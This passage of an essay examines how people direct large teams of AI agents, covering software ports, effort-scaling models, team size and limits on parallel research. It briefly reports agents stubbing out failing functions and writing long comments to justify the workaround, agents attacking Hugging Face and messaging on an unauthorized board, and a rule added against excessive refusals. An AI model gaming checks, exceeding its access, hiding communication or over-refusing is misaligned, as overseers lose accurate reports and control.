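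Sumner played a large part in the Bun project. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in Bun's code, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and looked for problems.

Sumner mainly supervised workflows rather than individual agents. With four workflows running at once, he could give each one two hours of an eight-hour day, whereas dividing the day among 64 agents would have left seven and a half minutes for each. When he found a fault, he changed the workflow to stop it producing that kind of fault. For example, when functions wouldn't compile, some agents replaced them with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify the workaround. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped a few hours later. One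 instruction corrected the work of many agents because they were all doing similar jobs. A researcher whose 64 agents were investigating unrelated questions would find fewer corrections that applied to all of them.

### Did delegation go furthest where a machine could check the result?

These cases broadly support the idea that people can delegate more when a machine can check the result. One engineer was willing to merge about a million new lines of code for Bun, given an existing program to compare them against and over a million automatic checks. Anthropic's research system had no such standard, and people had to discover that it was choosing poor sources.

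The C compiler project provides better evidence because the same team of agents worked on it before and after the tests changed. The agents couldn't divide the work when the only test was whether the whole kernel ran, but they could when a test showed which files were at fault. A good test can therefore help direct agents and prevent duplicate work, as well as check results, because each separate failure gives an agent something different to do.

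The SQLite experiment complicates the pattern, because all four versions from the newer system eventually passed the whole test suite even though Cursor hadn't told its agents that it existed. The manual may have described the correct behaviour in enough detail for the agents to check their own work. They may also have learned something about SQLite in training, since its code is public, although they had no access to the code or the internet during the experiment. A precise description of the goal might therefore be enough in some cases, even if nobody has written tests.

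Developers also tend to choose projects whose success is easy to demonstrate, so there are few attempts to delegate work that is hard to check. Among the software projects, the browser comes closest to such an attempt, and people had to revise its goal several times. Willison (2026) summarises a review in *The Claude C Compiler* by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code.

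All of the software projects also produced a new version of something that already existed, and people had long since decided what a C compiler, a browser and a database should do. Some research problems have a similar standard. If a training run fails and an earlier version worked, agents can swap parts between the two until they find the cause, much as Carlini's agents did with GCC. But a laboratory deciding whether a new idea about alignment is worth pursuing has no correct answer to compare with. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering on questions closer to this kind, and experts still rejected the agents' papers.

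### One person with an orchestrator for each project

An individual can use the same methods with much less engineering. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running a software company, Cindori, alone with the help of agents. Previously, he had run several agents at once and passed all the information between them himself, copying bug reports from one conversation to another and trying to remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

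Groth now has an orchestrator for each project or area of the business, such as customer support. The orchestrator leaves all the building to other agents. It assigns each desired result, such as a bug fix or a new feature, to one agent, which works on its own copy of the code, and a fresh agent then reviews the change. Another orchestrator oversees the whole company, follows up on stalled work and each morning sends Groth a list of what needs his attention.

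The amount of work rose sharply. One of his apps, Backdrop, received 363 commits between January and early September 2026, and 2,028 in two weeks around the start of October. The comparison exaggerates the increase, because he used to work for a day or more before saving a commit. Commit counts also don't measure how much the app improved.

Groth's agents also merged 662 pull requests for another app, Sensei, in five days. Spending five minutes on each would have taken him 11 hours a day for that app alone, so he must have left much of the checking to agents. He kept the decisions about taste, direction and money, and he says he is now the bottleneck. Orchestration relieved him of passing messages and tracking tasks, but it also gave him more decisions to make.

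### Training agents to cooperate

Most of these systems depend on detailed instructions about how agents should work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this dependence is temporary. Users once had to tell language models to think step by step, until training made the instruction unnecessary. Developers could similarly train agents to decide how many helpers to start, how to divide a task and how to handle conflicts. The agents doing the work will know more about it than someone who writes their roles in advance, so they should eventually make these decisions better.

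Some experience since then supports this argument. When Groth first used his arrangement with OpenAI's Codex, he still often had to go into individual conversations. After he moved to Claude Opus 5.5, the orchestrator followed up with other agents and brought him the right questions. He credits the model because the set-up was otherwise the same, though he also switched apps. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor attributes part of its progress to models that stay coherent for longer.

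But prompts still mattered a great deal in 2026. In January, Lin considered them more important than either the models or the orchestration software. Cursor later wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol for its SQLite experiment, but the model followed the existing prompts too literally and its agents went into runaway spirals. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts, so it used the older GPT-5.5. A better model can therefore create management work for people, at least until they learn how to instruct it.

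Cooperation between agents is sometimes undesirable, and their communication can also need supervision. METR found that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized board.

Training also can't remove every limit on teams. Epoch AI expects large gains only on tasks that divide into parts without much shared context. It believes most economically important tasks are like this, but acknowledges that nobody knows the true proportion. Developers would also need a way to reward good teamwork during training. They can reward a software team when its combined program passes its tests, but for open-ended research they would first have to decide which results deserve a reward, and experts can take days to judge a single paper.

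## Must human effort grow with the amount of work the agents do?

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that better agents reduce the human effort needed per unit of work, but that nearly all the effort people put into directing and checking agents still grows in proportion to the amount of work. For example, if an expert needs two days to judge one of an agent's papers, ten papers will take about twenty days. Better tools might cut the two days to one, but ten papers would still take ten times as long as one.

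### Four kinds of human effort

Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. Human effort has four parts: specification (telling the agent what is wanted), verification (checking the output), correction (fixing errors) and decomposition (dividing the task into pieces an agent can handle). Specification and decomposition belong to directing, while verification and correction belong to checking. Liang makes each part proportional to E, so that

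human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the effort per decision of verifying, correcting and decomposing.

He gives reasons for three of the four. A person has to supply whatever the agent can't infer, so specification grows with the number of novel decisions. Any meaningful check covers at least some fixed share of the output. And because an agent's small errors accumulate, a person has to step in at regular intervals, so a task twice as long needs twice as many corrections. He offers no separate argument for decomposition.

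Liang acknowledges that this isn't a proof. He calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping" and says he built the proportionality into the model. In his simulations, human effort grew in proportion to task size in all four set-ups, but this was almost inevitable because every simulated decision had the same chance of needing a person.

In the simulations, with 30% of decisions novel, people spent 0.84 units of effort per decision on an ordinary agent and 0.36 on a better one that caught most of its own mistakes. Specification accounted for 0.30 of that 0.36. Under Liang's assumptions, making agents more reliable soon stops saving much effort, because people still have to explain what they want.

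The real-world evidence Liang cites mostly concerns whether AI helps at all. In one randomized trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, which he attributes to the novelty of their tasks. The slowdown is consistent with high effort per decision, but the trial didn't compare small tasks with large ones, so it doesn't show how effort grows with task size.

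One of Liang's arguments points towards a rapid fall in human effort. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%, a person has to check after every 22 steps. Liang says that better agents lengthen this interval only slowly, because going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much engineering as going from 90% to 99%. But at 99.9% the interval is 223 steps, ten times as long. If Liang is right about the engineering, each such improvement takes about the same effort and cuts the number of checks to a tenth. The number of checks would still be proportional to the length of the task, but it might soon be very small.

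### What would break the proportionality

Liang assumes that the decisions in a task are roughly independent. In practice, one high-level instruction can settle many of them at once, as when a single rule from Sumner corrected dozens of agents. Liang replies that people have preferences they discover only when an agent violates them. Someone might give an agent $10,000 and ask for an app that earns $100,000 a year. The goal sounds complete until the agent proposes something in a legal grey area, or an app that will collapse after six months. He expects more of these surprises in more complex projects.

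Research goals have the same gaps, so Chen and colleagues had to add a rule against excessive refusals. But that one rule covered every later experiment. Humans need to add another when the agents find a new kind of undesirable solution, which is less likely in the five-hundredth experiment than in the fifth. Liang concedes that a hierarchy of goals could make effort grow somewhat more slowly than the task. He expects the difference to be small in practice but doesn't derive this.

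Machine checking removes another part of the effort. If a program can score the results, the time people spend on verification no longer depends on how many there are. Liang accepts this, but argues that specification remains, because a test that rejects a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. But an agent with a good test can keep trying until something passes. Liang allows for this in one of his own formulas, where agents settle 80% of the novel decisions themselves if automatic checking is perfect. On a task where 80% of decisions are novel, human effort per decision then falls from 0.87 to 0.18. Liang chose the share that agents settle, and nobody has measured it. Somebody also has to write the tests, which took most of Carlini's effort on the C compiler.

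Even without automatic tests, checking need not grow with output if the aim is to measure the overall quality of the work. A reviewer who judges a random sample of 400 results can estimate the share that are wrong to within about 5 percentage points, whether the agents produced 10,000 results or a million. The reviewer will still miss most of the individual errors, so a laboratory can hold its checking time constant for work where it can tolerate a known error rate, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

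The third weak assumption is that agents learn nothing during a task. If an agent remembered each answer and applied it to similar decisions, it would need to ask less and less often. Liang considers an agent whose chance of needing a person at the t-th decision is 1/t. The table compares this agent with one that never learns and one that learns more slowly.

| Chance that decision t needs a person | Human answers in 5,000 decisions | Human answers in 50,000 decisions |
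|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1/√t | 140 | 446 |
| 1/t | 9 | 11 |

The middle row contradicts Liang's boldest prediction, that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stays constant, with nothing in between. He calls it the prediction most likely to be wrong, and says learning is the most likely reason it would fail. He wrote in March 2026 that no current system learns like this, since agents add to their context during a task but don't change their weights. Written notes, such as the shared guide that Cursor's agents keep, achieve part of the effect. None of the developers has published how quickly questions to people become rarer in projects that keep such notes.

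Liang is more convincing in arguing that human effort stops growing only if all four of its parts do. If an agent learns a researcher's wishes perfectly but the researcher still reads every page it writes, the effort grows with the number of pages. In a scenario from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a developer of AI models tells its agents to "make important progress" in a hundred fields. Specifying the work takes almost no effort, but the agents might produce more in a month than the people in a field can read in a year.

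Liang also assumes that people know what they want at the start, but researchers often work this out only as results come in. He thinks this strengthens his case because it keeps them involved throughout. However, their effort may then depend on something other than the amount of work the agents do. For example, a researcher can spend a week on one surprising result but find little to react to in a thousand failed variations on one idea.

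### Smaller teams

People who direct agents also have to coordinate with each other. Liang's second model covers a team of n people, each with agents, who share a job of E decisions. The time they need is

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γnτ

Here c is the human effort per decision, β (beta) is the coordination that each extra colleague brings, and τ (tau) is how many times faster a person works with agents than without. The last term is the effort of integrating everyone's output, which Liang makes proportional to τ, with γ (gamma) setting its size. A bigger team divides the first term among more people but increases the other two. The fastest team has

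n* = √(cE / (β + γτ))

members. For a job of 5,000 decisions, Liang works out four cases:

| Agents | Speed with agents (τ) | Effort per decision (c) | Coordination per team member (β + γτ) | Best team | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 |
| Strong | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 |
| Frontier | 10 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 |

Without AI, 100 people each do 50 units of work and spend another 50 on coordination. With frontier agents, 500 units of human work remain, and 18 people each do about 28 units and spend about 27 on coordination. The team's total effort falls from 10,000 units to about 1,000, but the job still takes more than half as long as before.

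Liang calls this an "AI-era Brooks's Law". In his account, agents make large teams less efficient because each person produces more work for the others to integrate. But in his own example, the best team shrinks mostly because there is less work left for people to do. If c falls to 0.1 and coordination stays at 0.5, the best team has √(500/0.5), or about 32 people, who finish in 32 units of time. The fall in human work alone therefore makes the best team 3.2 times smaller. The extra integration makes it another 1.7 times smaller and increases the time from 32 to 55 units.

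The integration term is also open to question. The job has 5,000 decisions in every row of the table, so the amount of work to merge should be about the same however fast people produce it. Faster work might cause more conflicts, because more changes are in progress at once, but that depends on how people divide the job. Agents can also do much of the merging, as they do at Cursor. If they did all the extra integration, the best team would have 32 people instead of 18 and would finish about 40% sooner.

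Liang chose these numbers to illustrate the model rather than measuring them, so they can't support a claim as precise as his that five engineers with frontier agents can match fifty without them. (In the model, the five take 108 units of time and the fifty take 125.) The result also depends on the job staying the same size. With frontier agents, the best team for a job thirty times as large is again 100 people. A laboratory with plenty of ideas might keep all its staff and use its agents to attempt bigger projects.

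### A group of five and a laboratory of a hundred

If human effort grows in proportion to agents' work, the amount of agent work an organization can direct depends on how many hours its people have for it. For example, if five researchers each have four hours a day for their agents, and every agent-workday needs half an hour of attention, their 20 hours are enough for 40 agent-workdays a day. Under the same assumptions, a laboratory of 100 people can direct 800. Both manage eight agent-workdays per person, compared with the 3.1 that OpenAI reported for its research organization.

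Now suppose that better orchestration cuts the half hour to three minutes.

| Attention per agent-workday | Group of 5 | Laboratory of 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40 | 800 | 20 |
| 3 minutes | 400 | 8,000 | 20 |

The small group can now finish a project that needs 400 agent-workdays in one day instead of two working weeks. But the laboratory still directs twenty times as much work. This matters if the group is racing the laboratory to a result, or if its job is to check the laboratory's research. If its five people wanted to repeat the laboratory's experiments, they could repeat a twentieth of them, the same share as before the improvement.

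The ratio holds only while both the laboratory and the small group can pay for their agents. Wen and colleagues' experiment cost $22 per agent-hour. At that rate an agent-workday costs $176, and 400 of them cost about $70,000 a day. Suppose the small group can afford only 100. It reaches that limit when each agent-workday needs 12 minutes of attention. Below 12 minutes, budgets matter more than headcount, so cutting the time to three minutes doesn't let the group run more agents. If the laboratory can pay for all 8,000, at $1.4 million a day, the ratio rises from 20 to 80.

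*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in capability from gains in efficiency. More capable models raise the ceiling on research capacity, but capacity approaches that ceiling only as effective compute grows. More efficient models in effect add researchers, because the same chips can run more copies. A small group that has run out of money for compute needs cheaper agents more than it needs agents that require less supervision. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* predicts that model developers will be the first to run agents on the largest scale, and that more organizations will be able to afford such runs as prices fall.

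Assuming that everyone has four hours for agents favors the laboratory. If its 100 people each spend one of those hours coordinating with each other, they direct 600 agent-workdays at half an hour each, and the ratio falls to 15. When more agents work on the same problems, more of their experiments may also overlap.

On the other hand, some human effort doesn't grow with the amount of agent work, and that favours large organizations. Suppose somebody has to spend 10 hours a day maintaining the tests and the orchestration, however many agents there are. The small group has 10 hours left, enough for 20 agent-workdays, and the laboratory has 390, enough for 780. The ratio almost doubles to 39. So if Liang is wrong and people can do most supervision once for any number of agents, small groups would fall further behind, unless they can share or buy the tests and tools that a laboratory builds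 for itself.

### Fewer managers for people who direct agents

The calculation leaves out managers, whose main job is coordination. Some companies now employ fewer of them and give AI as the reason. In May 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure and security company, cut more than 1,100 jobs, about a fifth of its workforce. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said AI allows "more direct reports per manager while still measuring and mentoring our teams effectively". In *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*, Angelo (2026) reports that Prince called most of those who lost their jobs "measurers", a group in which he included middle managers and finance, legal and internal audit staff. The Decoder reports that he expects such cuts to become normal within a year.

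Hochstein, an engineer who works on incident management, opened *The coming coordination calamity* (2026) with Prince's sentence and argued that such companies will soon need more coordination, not less. Engineers who used to write code now have to coordinate several agents as well as coordinate with their colleagues. Managers with more people to look after also have more coordination to do, and may have agents to manage too.

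Hochstein, who once studied the productivity of people who program supercomputers, compares the situation to running a climate simulation on a supercomputer. The program divides the Earth into a grid and gives each processor a part of it, but the processors have to keep exchanging data at the edges of their parts. The network that carries this data distinguishes a supercomputer from a warehouse of ordinary machines. If managers are part of the network between teams, a company that adds engineers and agents while removing managers is adding processors while weakening the network that connects them.

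Prince mainly argues that AI can now measure an organization in more detail than its best employees could. But a precise count of what two engineers have merged doesn't settle which of them should give up an overlapping project. AI can help with that kind of problem too, though Groth's orchestrators left him with more decisions to make.

Cloudflare's experience doesn't yet show who is right. Prince and Zatlyn wrote in *Building for the future*, their email to staff, that the company's use of AI had grown by more than 600% in three months and that employees ran thousands of agent sessions a day. Among more than 5,000 employees, that may be only one or two sessions each, so few of them can have been directing large numbers of agents when the company made the cuts. Angelo also reports suspicion among business leaders that some companies blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The investor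 Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for overstaffed companies.

Cloudflare appears to have hired many engineers after the cuts. The Next Web (2026) cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that their number rose from 1,308 to 1,894 within weeks. If the number of engineering managers had stayed the same, each would have had 45% more engineers to manage on average, and with fewer managers the increase would be larger. The result would be informative if Cloudflare published how often its teams duplicate work or wait for decisions, but it hasn't. Much of its work is also routine compared with research, where plans change more often.

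### Research without people

Liang's limit comes from people, so it would disappear if agents did all the research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a limit on coordination would remain. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, is interested in whether automated research would cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep producing better AI systems ever faster.

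Economic models of this process usually assume that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, though each doubling may add less relative to its cost than the last. If one doubling makes progress 1.4 times as fast, ten make it 29 times as fast and twenty make it more than 800 times as fast, with no upper limit.

Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, build them and test them, usually over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the factory could use more engineers. He calls anything that does this "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's agent teams as another example. The pace of research is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers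 or the technology for using them together. Suppose a laboratory has a million agents but can usefully employ only 10,000 at once. Another million would add nothing, but orchestration that could handle 20,000 would double the laboratory's effective workforce.

What happens after AI research is automated depends on how fast this technology improves:

| Speed of improvement in parallelization technology | Result |
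|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier advances | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but without continual acceleration |

Forecasters have often relied on evidence that AI algorithms improve faster than the research effort behind them. Trammell says that such improvement is still necessary for an explosion on a fixed stock of computers, but is no longer enough to show that one will happen. He thinks some kind of explosion is still likely, and that its timing is harder to predict than the usual models suggest.

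He also gives reasons to expect agents to coordinate much better than people. New agents can start with identical weights and context, and can exchange code, experiment logs and data without years of education. Unlike human researchers, they presumably won't leave to found a competitor. He expects the switch from people to agents to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. That number would still have a limit, and a fast-growing population of agents could reach it. Some experiments also consist of steps that must happen in order, and only faster chips or similar advances would shorten those experiments.

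Agents are easy to brief because they have identical weights, but this also makes them think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers this sameness a severe limitation of current systems, but he expects developers to eventually produce teams of agents more varied than any human team, because models are much easier to alter than brains.

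Cursor's newer orchestration produced far fewer merge conflicts, which shows that parallelization technology can improve quickly. But this was a single improvement, designed by people. Trammell's three cases differ in how fast further improvements would come once agents had to find them.

### How many agents can a problem use?

To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Experimenters would record the progress each group makes in a fixed period and look for the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They would then introduce better coordination tools and measure how far that point moves.

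Improvements become harder to find as a group makes progress, so a large group might slow down even if its coordination were perfect. Comparing 100 agents working for a day with one agent working for 100 days could separate the two effects. Both would use the same total time and face the same shortage of easy improvements, so a lower score for the 100 agents would measure the loss from working in parallel. The paper that accompanies Trammell's article also suggests going through the history of improvements to NanoGPT to see which depended on earlier ones and which people could have found at the same time.

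Nobody has run the full experiment, but several recent ones come close. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that on a similar problem, training the small language model nanochat, four agents working in parallel did no better than one. Four agents did do better on the study's other three tasks, by 21% on one of them, but on most tasks progress flattened as the agents' sessions grew longer, and letting them communicate didn't prevent this. A lack of good ideas left to find can't fully explain the flattening, because on one task a team whose agents periodically discarded their session history finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs.

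Gao and colleagues had more success on nanochat. Starting from a version that was already well tuned, their team of agents found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. The single agent never proposed the first change that worked for the team. The opposite results for nanochat suggest that a team's organization matters at least as much as its size, as one would expect from Trammell's argument.

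*AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares ways of organizing agents that speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles produced kernels that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents working independently, and in 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those from agents that shared experience but had no specialized roles. Because the second range reaches higher than the first, sharing without roles must have done worse than no sharing in at least one case. A coordination tool can therefore reduce the number of agents that can usefully work on a problem, perhaps by leading them all to the same idea.

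*GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that coordinate through a shared code repository without a planner. Each agent announces what it is about to do and can withdraw if another is already doing it. On a benchmark of rebuilding programs from their documentation, the score rose from 73.1% with 100 agent sessions to 79.4% with 500. A single agent told repeatedly to continue stayed between 63% and 65%. As the number of sessions grew, the gains shrank and the agents had a longer record to read. However, only five agents worked at a time, so these results are better evidence about adding work over time than about adding agents in parallel.

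In a research task from the same study, two teams of 12 agents spent 72 hours improving the design of a language model. The team with eight graphics chips for its experiments reduced the model's error from 3.147 to 2.890, and the team with four reduced it to 2.894, so doubling the chips made almost no difference in this one comparison. The team with eight chips combined parallel and sequential work. Agents on other branches of the project had separately developed four of the six changes in its final design, but one of those four began as a failed attempt that another agent extended two days later.

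That is relevant to a disagreement between Liang and Trammell. Liang believes that each new insight depends on the one before, so faster thinking speeds up discovery but more agents don't. He offers little evidence for this, and the combined design suggests that some discoveries can be made in parallel. Trammell leaves the balance between faster thinking and more agents for experiments to determine.

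Parallel work should help most where each experiment is slow and doesn't depend on the others. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controls its own robot and copies successful methods from the other agents. Adding agent-robot pairs sharply reduced the time needed to find a method that usually worked.

An experiment on NanoGPT could also show when extra agents stop being worth their price. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in a public contest to train NanoGPT faster costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If ten more agents cost $5,000 and added only 1%, paying people would be cheaper. However, the contest has a single score that a program can compute, so the number of agents worth paying for could be much lower in research that somebody has to interpret.
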